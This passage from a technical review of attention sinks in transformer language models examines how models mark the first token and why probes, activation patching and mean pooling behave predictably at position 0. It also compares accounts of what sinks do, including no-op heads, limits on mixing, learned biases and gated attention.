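| Llama-3.1-8B (Peng and colleagues) | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (Peng and colleagues) | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| 120M model, BOS always first in training (Barbero and colleagues) | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| 120M model, BOS before each document (Barbero and colleagues) | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the small drop comes entirely from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the share is 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without it. This fits the circuit well, because the BOS embedding is recognisable immediately, while an ordinary token carries the marker only after two layers.

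Mistral loses almost all its attention sinks, so its marker for the first position must depend on the BOS embedding. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding-window attention. They argue that the first token soon drops out of the window during training, so Mistral never learned to mark the first position independently of the token there. In Llama's training, the first token always stayed visible.

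The third row of the table counts against this explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained the model in that row with a mask that let every token attend to BOS, and its sinks still disappeared when they removed BOS.

A better candidate is whether tokens other than BOS occupied position 0 during training. In the third row, every training sequence began with BOS, so the model could rely on that one embedding and had no chance to learn what to do with another token there. In the fourth row, BOS stood at the start of each document, but the training sequences were fixed-length chunks that could begin mid-document. Ordinary tokens therefore often occupied position 0, and the model learned to use them as sinks too. A model trained without BOS had sinks in 65% of its heads, whether or not the test texts began with a marker.

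This explanation would apply to Mistral only if its training sequences always started with BOS, which neither paper establishes. It also doesn't explain why removing BOS ruined the small model's predictions but slightly improved Mistral's. Mistral evidently has some other way of working without a sink on these short texts. Peng and colleagues suggest this too, but leave the details for future work.

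Ruscio and colleagues moved the BOS token to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. It received an average attention weight of 0.92 from the strongest head, while the ordinary token now at position 0 still received up to 0.59. In this model, both a token's identity and its position seem to affect how much attention it receives.

Their other test is hard to reconcile with this. When they replaced BOS at position 0 with a random uncommon token, the strongest weight fell below 0.05, whereas Peng and colleagues found sinks in 79% of the same model's heads after removing BOS. The replacement token's rarity probably doesn't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the vocabulary develops massive activations at position 0 in the related Llama 3 8B. Until someone repeats both measurements on the same texts and layers, the broader evidence favours a positional marker in Llama models.

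### Repeated tokens mistaken for first tokens

If the circuit responds to a lack of averaging, repetition should trigger it too. Suppose the whole input consists of one token, repeated many times, in a model that encodes position only by rotating queries and keys. Every position starts with the same embedding and thus the same value vector v. The attention output is then

Σp_i v = v Σp_i = v

whatever the weights are. Each copy receives exactly the output that position 0 receives, and the feed-forward block turns equal inputs into equal states. The same holds in every later layer, so the hundredth copy has the same hidden state as the first.

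With a BOS token in front, the match is only approximate, because the copies can also attend to BOS. In a head that scores all tokens equally, BOS gets half the weight at the first copy and 1/101 at the hundredth, so later copies resemble an isolated token more closely.

Language models can fail when repeating a word many times, and Yona and colleagues linked this failure to attention sinks in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). According to Li and colleagues' summary of the finding, the feed-forward amplification that marks the first token also produces massive activations at repeated tokens. Their own explanation is that averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce the variance, so the circuit responds to the copies as it does to a first token.

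Peng and colleagues found that starting a text with eight BOS tokens instead of one raised Llama-3.2-1B's loss on the rest of the text from 3.22 to 3.92. When they removed BOS and repeated the first ordinary token eight times, the loss rose less, from 3.32 to 3.66.

Whether a model loses its attention sink on repeated tokens depends on how it encodes position. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave several models only "the the the" as input. Llama 2 lost its sink, and so did Bloom, which encodes position by penalizing attention to distant tokens. In both models, attention spread across the copies. GPT-2 kept its sink because it adds a different learned vector at each position, so the copies differ before the first attention block.

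GPT-2 also distinguishes the first position through the constant bias it adds to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) shows that, in the upper two thirds of the network, the key derived from the first position's encoding points in much the same direction as this bias, while the keys of all other positions tend to point away from it. The bias therefore raises the attention score of position 0 relative to the other positions, whatever the text contains.

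## What can probes, patching and pooling show at the first position?

Most methods for studying hidden states depend on comparison. A probe needs states that differ between classes of text, and activation patching needs states that differ between two runs. In a model that puts a BOS token before every input, the state at position 0 is the same for every text, so a probe there can't distinguish the classes and patching that state from one run into another changes nothing. Averages that include position 0 can obscure differences between texts because the constant state there is so large.

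### The best score a probe can get

Suppose someone trains a probe on the hidden state at position 0 of a Llama model to recognise texts about animals. In the collection, 70% of the texts are about animals and 30% are not. Every text produces the same vector, so the probe returns the same probability p each time. This limits its score on all three of the usual measures:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The probe has to give one answer for all texts, so it does best by always answering "animals", which is right 70% of the time.
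- Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. Here it comes to −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The minimum is at p = 0.7 and equals 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the labels. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)
- AUC is the probability that a random animal text gets a higher score than a random other text, with ties counting as half. Every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

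These are the information bounds from the proof in the units that probing papers use, so they hold for any probe at any layer.

A probe's score at the first position can be predicted exactly for a given test set. If 141 of 200 test texts are about animals, a probe that has learned the majority answer scores 70.5% at every layer. An ordinary baseline predicts a score only to within sampling error, which is about six percentage points either way for 200 texts.

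### What a better score would mean

If a probe at position 0 beats these limits, its input must have varied between texts. There are five likely causes:

| Cause | What varies in the probe's input | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| No BOS token | The first word | Many different tokens at position 0. The advantage disappears among texts with the same first word |
| Different templates for the two classes | The first token of the template | Each class has its own token at position 0 |
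| Indexing error | The token at position 1 | All texts start with the same token, but the saved vectors differ even before the first layer |
| Left padding | A dummy token or the BOS token | Two different vectors before the first layer. The advantage disappears when each text runs alone |
| Faulty mask | Later text | Identical vectors before the first layer, different ones from some layer on |

The quickest check is to list the tokens at position 0 and then compare the vectors saved before the first layer. If the tokens differ, the cause is one of the first two. If the tokens match but the vectors differ, the software saved the wrong row. If the vectors are identical before the first layer but differ in later layers, attention has let in information from later tokens.

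Templates affect a probe at position 0 only if they change the first token. If both classes start with BOS, any difference between their templates comes after position 0 and can't affect it. But if one class uses a chat format that opens with a control token and the other is raw text, the probe can separate them perfectly.

Left padding exposes the length of a text. In a batch of eight prompts with different lengths, the software pads the seven shorter ones, so only the longest has its BOS token in the first row. The probe can therefore detect which prompts were long, and length is often related to the label. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, the number of tokens in a programming task predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt would succeed. The researchers probed the last token of the prompt, where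 length is also a confounder, and removed its linear effect from every coordinate.

Such a leak may leave accuracy at 70%, because the longest prompts could still be mostly about animals. AUC and log loss are more sensitive, so all three are worth reporting.

Rounding error can also mislead a probe if preprocessing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. At position 0, a coordinate may vary only because of rounding error, which the division scales up to the size of a normal signal. Rounding error can depend on prompt length, so the probe may again be detecting length. Leaving out any coordinate whose spread is no larger than a few rounding steps prevents this.

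### A negative control that costs nothing

A negative control is a test in which a sound experiment should find nothing. Position 0 is a good one for models with a BOS token, because researchers who save hidden states usually have it already. They can train the same probe there with the same labels, and its score should exactly match the share of the most common label. For a model without a BOS token, they can put any fixed token in front of every text.

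The better-known control for probes changes the labels instead. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), out of concern that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, whatever the hidden states contain. In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout. The probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the resulting measure:

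selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity means that the probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the hidden states.

Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to control tasks' assumption that hidden states can't contain information about random labels. A state that identifies the word contains all the information needed to look up its random tag. This ambiguity doesn't arise at position 0, because the state there provably contains nothing about the text.

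The two controls detect different faults. The input at position 0 is constant, so a probe has nothing to memorise there. Even a very large probe passes the test, and only a control task would show that it is too large. The position 0 test would also miss text duplicated across the training and test sets, but it detects padding errors, wrong indices and broken masks, which a control task with random labels can miss.

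*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends control tasks to position. It probes states from a model's written-out reasoning, where success was more common at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising where a state comes from. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by 0.284 in AUC on average, so they had picked up more than position. Any probe trained on many positions at once needs a check like this, since the marker at position 0 makes that position especially easy to recognise.

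Removing the causal mask for the first token provides a positive control. When Zhu and colleagues did this for the BOS token in one layer, the input could be identified from the token's state far better than chance. If a pipeline finds information about the input only when the mask is removed, it is probably working.

### A published probe at position 0

Ruscio and colleagues probed position 0 in three models. They took 64 Wikipedia passages, balanced across four topics, and trained a logistic regression to predict the topic from the hidden state at a given layer and position. They split the passages into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four (five-fold cross-validation). In three layers of Qwen-2.5-3B where position 0 drew nearly all the attention of at least one head, the probe scored 21.9%, and chance is 25%. They conclude that attention sinks contain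 no decodable content.

Qwen has no BOS token, so these scores come from the first words of Wikipedia passages and can't show what a BOS token would contain. They suggest that a passage's first word carries little information about its topic, or that the marker at position 0 hides that information.

In the two models that have BOS at position 0, the causal mask prevents that position from carrying information about later tokens, so the published probe scores of 31% for Llama-3.2-1B and 34% for Mistral-7B are too high. With 64 texts, deviations of this size usually look like luck, since 34% is only six more correct answers than the 25% expected by chance.

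But this kind of luck isn't possible when the input is constant. Each topic has 16 texts, so the more of them there are in the training groups, the fewer there are in the test group. The probe predicts the most common topic in the training groups, which is always the least common in the test group. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 25% in any of the five rounds.

The same paper contains strong evidence that the state was constant. Across eight prompts, the standard deviation at position 0 was exactly zero at every measured layer of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Something other than the BOS state must therefore have entered the probe, or the topics weren't evenly balanced. An imbalance alone would not explain the scores well, because both models received the same passages and should then have had the same score.

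An indexing error is possible. In the same table, the strongest head in Mistral gives BOS an average weight of only 0.27 when BOS is at position 0, but 0.94 when it is at position 8. If the probe and the attention measurement both used the wrong row in the default runs, that would explain both the low weight and the high probe score. This is a guess, and Ruscio and colleagues don't explain the scores.

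Their comparison with other positions is also weak. The highest topic score they report is 41.5%, or about 27 of 64 texts, from a position in Mistral that receives little attention. A probe with no information would score at least this high about once in 500 attempts, and with 32 layers and 256-token passages, there were over 8,000 combinations of layer and position from which to pick a maximum. Later positions surely contain information about the topic, but these scores are poor evidence for it. The conclusion about BOS tokens is correct because of the mask and doesn't depend on the probe results.

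Plots of position 0 also need careful interpretation, because the first token may or may not be BOS. Sun and colleagues omitted BOS from most of the experiments in their 2024 paper, so their plots of the first position show the state of an ordinary word. When they added BOS, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed in the same places, but some of those in Mixtral-8x7B moved to BOS.

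When a BOS token is prepended, a plot of position 0 can still show how the state there changes from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) compares states by cosine similarity in five Llama models and finds that the states of other tokens become more similar to the state at position 0 in later layers. The state at position 0 keeps its direction, so the increase must come from changes in the other tokens' states, which depend on the text. It is therefore not evidence that position 0 carries information about the text.

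### Patching a vector with itself

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the state from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. In denoising, the researcher copies a state from the clean prompt's run into the corrupted prompt's run and checks whether the right answer comes back, which tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies a state from the corrupted run into the clean one and checks whether the right answer disappears, which tests whether the state is necessary.

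Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted one is "The capital of Italy is". If both start with BOS, their states at position 0 are identical at every layer, so patching one over the other doesn't change the answer. The same is true at each token of "The capital of", because the prompts are still identical up to that point.

Patching results often appear as a grid of layers and positions, coloured by the size of the effect. In such a grid the column for position 0 is blank by construction. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores position 0, because the experiment never changed anything there. (A visible effect would point to a bug, or to rounding.)

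What patching can find depends on what differs between the prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with GPT-2 small completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the name "Mary" into the answer. Patching missed at least two of them when only the second "John" was corrupted, but picked them out clearly when the earlier mentions of both names were corrupted. Position 0 is the extreme case because the prompts have no difference there to trace.

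Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings. If they also add noise to the BOS embedding, patching the clean state back in at the first position may have a large effect. The patch repairs a state that is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't restore any information about the prompt.

If a model has no BOS token, two prompts may start with different words. Patching position 0 from one prompt into the other then transfers only the effects of that first word, so any change in the output is due to it.

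### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes or replaces a state, and steering shifts it in a chosen direction. Unlike patching between two prompts, both can put a vector at position 0 that the model would never produce there, which may change the output a great deal.

The simplest ablation is to leave out the BOS token. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), this raises the perplexity of every Gemma model tested. The massive activations also disappear in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, but only shrink in the Gemma 3 models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) summarises similar findings by Barbero and colleagues and notes that the damage can be especially large in long contexts.

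Replacing the BOS state with a foreign vector changes the model's output, but this doesn't show that BOS stored information about the text. The model learned its weights with a certain vector at position 0, and later layers depend on it. Similarly, a program that uses the number π will fail if someone overwrites π, even though π contains no information about the program's input. Patching in the BOS state from another text has no effect, so the model depends on the vector but not on anything specific to the text.

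Changing how strongly later tokens attend to position 0 can also alter the output. ZeroTuning multiplies this attention by a factor for each head without changing the token's content. Zhu and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method. It raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on maths questions from 70.05% to 76.35% with the same prompts, but Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four image benchmarks fell from 77.26% to 74.82%. Position 0 doesn't need to store any context for either change to occur, because more attention to a constant means less attention to everything else.

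Models also don't need a BOS token to work well. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training texts had one. After the longer training run, the model with BOS scored 59.13% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and the model without it scored 59.03%. The dependence found by ablation is learned in training, and a model trained on different data learns a different one.

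Some replacement experiments are harder to interpret. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random word, early attention scores depended 40% less on absolute position. They attribute this to the loss of a fixed "fingerprint" at position 0. However, they had removed the causal mask for these runs, so position 0 could attend to the whole text and its state was no longer fixed. The result can't be applied to the model in normal use.

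### Averaging in a constant

Many analyses summarise a text by averaging its hidden states, which is called mean pooling. If the average includes position 0, two unrelated texts can look nearly identical.

Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have the same vector f, of length 1,000, at position 0. The other 99 vectors in each text have length 10 and are perpendicular to f, to each other and to all the vectors in the other text. Without position 0, the cosine similarity of the two texts' average vectors would be 0.

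With position 0, the only shared part is f. Before division by 100, the dot product of the two sums is 1,000² = 1,000,000. The squared length of each sum is 1,000,000 + 99 × 10² = 1,009,900. The division cancels out of the cosine, which is

1,000,000 / 1,009,900 ≈ 0.990

In general, if f is r times as long as the other vectors and the texts have n tokens, the cosine is r² / (r² + n − 1):

| Length at position 0 relative to other tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
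|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 14 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Real hidden states aren't perpendicular, so real texts have some similarity to begin with, but the ratios are realistic. Ruscio and colleagues found a ratio of about 14 in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that the BOS state at layer 2 of Mistral-7B is hundreds of times as large as the median token's. The two figures probably differ because ordinary states grow in later layers while the state at position 0 stays about the same size.

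Subtracting the average over all texts removes the constant only if every text has the same number of tokens. In a text of n tokens, the vector f contributes f/n to the pooled vector, and this contribution has norm 20 when n is 50 and norm 5 when n is 200. The pooled vector therefore contains information about the text's length, although the state at position 0 does not. A probe on pooled vectors could use this information whenever length is related to the label.

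Leaving out position 0 before averaging is safer but may not be enough, since the vector at the first line break in Mistral-7B is also hundreds of times as large as the median token's. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging deals with both large vectors, and corresponds to the first row of the table.

Measures of how varied a model's states are have the same problem. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examines how the states of a text seem to collapse into a few directions in the middle layers, and proves that a BOS state much longer than the others must produce one dominant direction. In the example above, f alone accounts for 99% of the total squared length. An entropy-based count of the directions in use is about 1.1 with position 0 and 99 without it. A single vector that is the same for every text can therefore make the text look compressed.

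The first position can also affect probes trained on all positions together. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the next token from the states of a standard model and of one with an extra attention gate that suppresses massive activations. The next token was easier to predict from the gated model's states. Rescaling every coordinate left only a small gap, in layers 8 to 17, where the standard model has its massive activation at the first token. Leaving out the first position removed that gap too, so the standard model's states at other positions were about as informative as the gated model's.

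### Why sparse autoencoders leave out BOS

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction, or "feature", stands for something a person can understand. The autoencoder learns by minimising the squared difference between the original state and its reconstruction.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes states from BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. With the numbers from the pooling example, a reconstruction of the BOS state that is off by just 1% has an error of length 10, or 100 when squared, which is as large as the error from missing an ordinary state completely. If BOS states were included, training would focus heavily on reconstructing one vector that never changes and carries no information about the text.

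Including BOS would also distort the scaling. *Gemma Scope* divides all states by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. In the example, this number is 10 without BOS, which gives the ordinary states a length of 1 as intended. Including BOS would raise it to about 100 and shrink those states to a length of 0.1.

An autoencoder trained without special tokens has never received a BOS state, so the features it finds at position 0 aren't reliable. If the model has no BOS token, excluding special tokens leaves the first word and its massive activations in the training data, so tokens have to be filtered by position instead.

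### Text embeddings and repeated input

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Software such as search engines uses embeddings to find texts with related meanings. A decoder can produce an embedding, but not from position 0, where the vector would be the same for every text. The usual choice is the hidden state of the last token, because only that token can attend to the entire text. Another option is the mean of the hidden states of all tokens.

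The best pooling method depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared these two methods with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. Last-token pooling was best at recognising environmental topics in company texts, and max pooling was best for social and governance topics. Max pooling is more sensitive to outliers, so a large positive value at position 0 would give that coordinate the same pooled value for every text.

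Last-token pooling depends heavily on how the text ends. In a small test in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) added one random token to the end of each sentence, and last-token embeddings no longer worked well. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), last-token embeddings also became much worse as texts got longer, while mean pooling was more stable.

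The causal mask harms mean pooling in a different way, because the average includes early tokens, whose states contain no information about later tokens. Springer and colleagues give the example "She loves summer but dislikes the heat". The sentence "She loves summer for the warm evenings" has identical states for its first three words, so averaging makes the two sentences look more alike than they are. Any two texts with the same opening share states in this way, just as all texts that start with a BOS token share the state at position 0.

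"Echo embeddings" work around this limit by giving the model the text twice and averaging only over the second copy. The mask still applies, but the first word of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. A test of this method used sentences with identical first halves and averaged only over the first half of the second copy. The embeddings of sentences with the same meaning were typically more similar than those of sentences with different endings. With only one copy of the text, the embeddings of those first halves would have been identical.

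On a standard collection of embedding tests, repeating the input improved the score by over 9% for models without further training. For models trained specifically for embeddings, the gain was only about 0.7%, so training can provide most of the same benefit. Repetition also doubles the input length.

Newer methods use a different order or try to avoid the second copy. *ReverseEOL* (2026) also gives the model the text in reverse, which lets the opening words attend to the rest. *Causal2Vec* (2025) first runs the text through a separate model without a causal mask, averages the result into one vector, and places it in front of the text as an extra token that all later tokens can attend to. If this token were at position 0, its state would contain information about the text. The proof would still hold, because the state would depend only on the first input vector, which would now be different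 for every text.

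## What do later tokens gain by attending to the first token?

Later tokens can't learn anything about the text from position 0, yet many heads give it most of their attention. This mainly lets later tokens take in less from other tokens, because the softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, and any weight on position 0 doesn't go to tokens with content. The first token also adds a small constant vector to each output, which later layers may have learned to use.

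### Splitting a head's output

When the token at position i attends to the positions available to it, the head averages their value vectors. Writing the first position separately gives

o_i = a_i0 v₀ + Σ a_ij v_j (sum over j = 1 to i)

where a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The head computes v₀ from the fixed state, so v₀ is the same for every text with the same first token. The weight a_i0 can differ from text to text and from position to position.

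Suppose v₀ is (0.1, 0) and every other position has the value vector (0, 2). Two tokens that give position 0 different weights then receive different outputs:

| Weight on position 0 | Part from position 0 | Part from other positions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.09, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0.09, 0.2) |
| 0.2 | (0.02, 0) | (0, 1.6) | (0.02, 1.6) |

The first coordinate comes entirely from v₀, and it still differs between the rows. Anyone who knew v₀ could divide that coordinate by 0.1 and recover the weight. So context does show in what a token receives from position 0, but only through the weight, which is

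a_i0 = exp(s_i0) / Σ exp(s_ij) (sum over j = 0 to i)

with s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d. The key k₀ is as constant as v₀, apart from a rotation that depends only on position. The query q_i comes from the hidden state at position i, and the competing keys come from the hidden states at positions 1 to i. Any context that affects a_i0 was therefore already present at those positions before the head ran.

The competing keys alone can change the first token's weight a great deal. If the first token scores 5 and 99 other tokens score 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.60. With the same score, its weight drops to 0.23 if one of the 99 scores 6 instead, and to 0.13 if there are 999 other tokens at 0.

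The first row of the table also shows why attention weights can be misleading. Position 0 has 90% of the weight, but the other positions contribute more than twice as much to the output because v₀ is so short.

### A way for a head to do nothing

Many heads perform a specialised function that is irrelevant to most tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. BOS has a small value vector in this head, so the head's output is close to zero when there is no preceding apostrophe. They call this an approximate no-op, an operation that changes almost nothing.

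The first token often has a small value vector. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token has much smaller keys and values than other tokens, despite its massive activations. Its key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which outweighs its short length. The first token therefore attracts a lot of attention but contributes little to the attention output of later tokens.

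In *Sparse attention 5*, Ziming Liu (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which no token helps predict the next one. The ideal weight on every earlier token would be zero, but the softmax can't produce that, so the model had to put some attention on them. It gave much of its attention to BOS and some to frequent tokens. Without BOS, frequent tokens became the sinks, so BOS is a convenient place for unneeded attention but not the only one.

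If the fixed total causes the sink, removing it should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. For this comparison, they rescaled the sigmoid weights afterward to sum to one. When the model itself rescaled the weights during training, 30.24% of heads had a sink. In a model with a billion parameters, removing the fixed total reduced the share from 45.11% to 2.46%, but the loss was slightly worse.

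The training objective also affects how much attention the first token receives. Rizwan and colleagues trained eight-layer models with about a million parameters to look up a value in a noisy sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the models also had to predict the next symbol at every position, compared with 4.9% when they were trained to predict only the answer. This fits the no-op reading, because predicting at every position creates many cases where a head has nothing useful to fetch.

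Rizwan and colleagues also conclude that the sink did not help retrieval, since the models found the right value about equally often in both cases (32.0% and 33.3%). This conclusion is weaker because naming any value from the sequence would score 25%, so the models were doing little retrieval that a sink could help with.

### A brake on mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink has a benefit for the network as a whole. Attention mixes the states of different tokens, and a deep model does this dozens of times. Too much mixing makes the states hard to tell apart. (The convergence theorem by Wu and colleagues describes the extreme case.)

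Weight on position 0 slows this down. If the content value in the example changes from (0, 2) to (0, 3), the output changes by 0.1 when position 0 has a weight of 0.9, and by 0.8 when it has a weight of 0.2. After a second head with the same weights, the change is 0.01 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. This calculation leaves out the residual sum, which preserves each token's own state in both cases.

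Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing a single word in a text and measuring how much this altered the hidden states at other positions in each layer of Gemma 7B. The change spread less to other tokens when the text began with BOS than when it did not.

The experiment supports the idea that attending to the first token limits mixing, but Gemma models also predict text worse without BOS, so the wider spread could partly come from giving the model input it never learned to handle. Training experiments avoid this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on contexts of different lengths and found stronger sinks in those trained on longer contexts, as expected if more tokens increase the risk of over-mixing.

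The no-op and anti-mixing readings are compatible, because both rely on the same large weight and small value vector. The no-op reading explains a sink's usefulness by a single head having nothing to fetch, while the anti-mixing reading explains it by the accumulated effect of all heads over many layers. A calibration run by Rizwan and colleagues gives weak evidence for the no-op reading at a fixed length and depth. Randomising half of the symbols in the sequence, instead of the 15% used in an earlier setting, raised the first token's share of attention from 9.5% to 43.8%. But they ran each setting only once, and the variation between random seeds in their ordinary models was slightly larger than this increase.

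### A learned bias

A bias in a neural network is a learned constant that the model adds whatever the input is. Sun and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on massive activations that attention sinks act as biases. If nearly every token gives position 0 a similar weight, position 0 adds nearly the same vector, a_i0 v₀, to each token's attention output.

They tested this by giving each head an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. This reduced the massive activations, presumably because the model no longer had to build a bias out of the first token. Gu and colleagues then took the idea apart by adding the key and the value separately:

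| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink at the addition | Heads with a sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink depended on the key. A key with a value of zero took over the sink completely, even though it could only absorb attention weight, while a value without a key had almost no effect.

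Gu and colleagues also tried adding keys with fixed, nonzero value vectors. As these vectors got longer, attention moved back to the first token. With the longest version of one vector, only 1.51% of heads had a sink at the added key, while 25.88% had one at the first token. Training can shrink the first token's value vector but not the fixed one. So in these small models, the useful bias was on the attention weights, and a constant in the output was undesirable. This makes the bias reading similar to the no-op reading.

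### Replacing the sink with a gate

A head that could scale down its own output wouldn't need a sink for that purpose. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a control, called a gate. The model multiplies each coordinate of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

õ_i = σ(x_i W_g) ⊙ o_i

Here x_i is the hidden state at position i, W_g is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. If the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

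In their 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also tested weaker versions, and Rizwan and colleagues reproduce the figures:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head, on the output | 4.8% | 94 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors only | 29.7% | 125 |
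| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |

Only the gate set separately for each head and each attending token removed most of the sink. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives the attention, so it can't turn a head off for one attending token and leave it on for another. The no-op reading predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule out the anti-mixing reading, since a nearly closed gate also keeps out content from other tokens.

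The gated model also performed better on long inputs. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, it scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the model without a gate. A model therefore doesn't need a large sink at the first token to use a long context. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, production models such as Qwen3-Next now use the gated design.

Rizwan and colleagues did not see this result in their small models. The first token's share of attention averaged 31.6% without a gate and was 26.1% with one. They rightly call the comparison inconclusive, because the three training runs without a gate gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

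The small models probably had not learned to close their gates, so their heads still needed another way to contribute little to the output. Their average gate value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, while Qiu and colleagues reported 0.116 after trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how long models take to learn to close a gate, but little about what a closed gate does.

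### Heads that matter despite their sinks

If a sink lets a head do nothing, heads with strong sinks might be dispensable. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested this on models that process video, audio and text together. They removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and measured the effect on AVHBench, which tests whether a model claims to hear or see things that aren't there.

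Removing head 3 in layer 15, which has a sink score of 0.76, improved the overall result by 1.36%, but removing head 10 in layer 24, which has a score of 0.78, worsened it by 3.91%. Removing the head with the highest score of the six listed, 0.88, also worsened the result. These examples come from a larger sweep, so chance may have enlarged some of the differences, but they are enough to reject the idea that a high sink score makes a head redundant.

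The results of removing heads don't show that the sink itself supplies anything specific to the input. Removing a head deletes both the part of its output that comes from the sink and the part that comes from other positions, and the second part can be larger even at a sink weight of 0.9. The sink score is also an average over many tokens, so the apostrophe head in Gemma would score very high even though removing it would hurt performance wherever there is an apostrophe.

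In a second experiment, Yoo and colleagues set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink in all layers. Accuracy on AVUT, a set of questions about videos, fell from 65.79% to 61.31%. The accuracy of a second model, SALMONN2+, fell further on another test, DailyOmni, from 51.71% to 37.76%. Zeroing the top five coordinates lowered it to 25.98%.

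Yoo and colleagues conclude that the sink's key contains meaningful information that shapes attention. This is true in the same sense that a model's weights contain information. The key determines how much attention the sink absorbs. Without it, that attention moves to other tokens, which then contribute more than they did during training. A constant key is enough to explain the loss, which is expected under all three readings.

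Their main claim is that the sink's value vector acts as a "global signal" for the whole representation. The argument uses the same split of a head's output as above, and they describe the sink's part as a shared bias added uniformly to every token. (It is only roughly uniform, because a_i0 varies.)

To test the claim, Yoo and colleagues rotated the head outputs of all other tokens towards the sink's value vector. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on all three parts of AVHBench. The tokens then attended less to the sink, which the researchers suggest is because the rotation gave them the bias directly. This is evidence that a constant in the output is useful, although the small models Gu and colleagues studied could do without one. The gains are small, though, and the two groups studied very different models.

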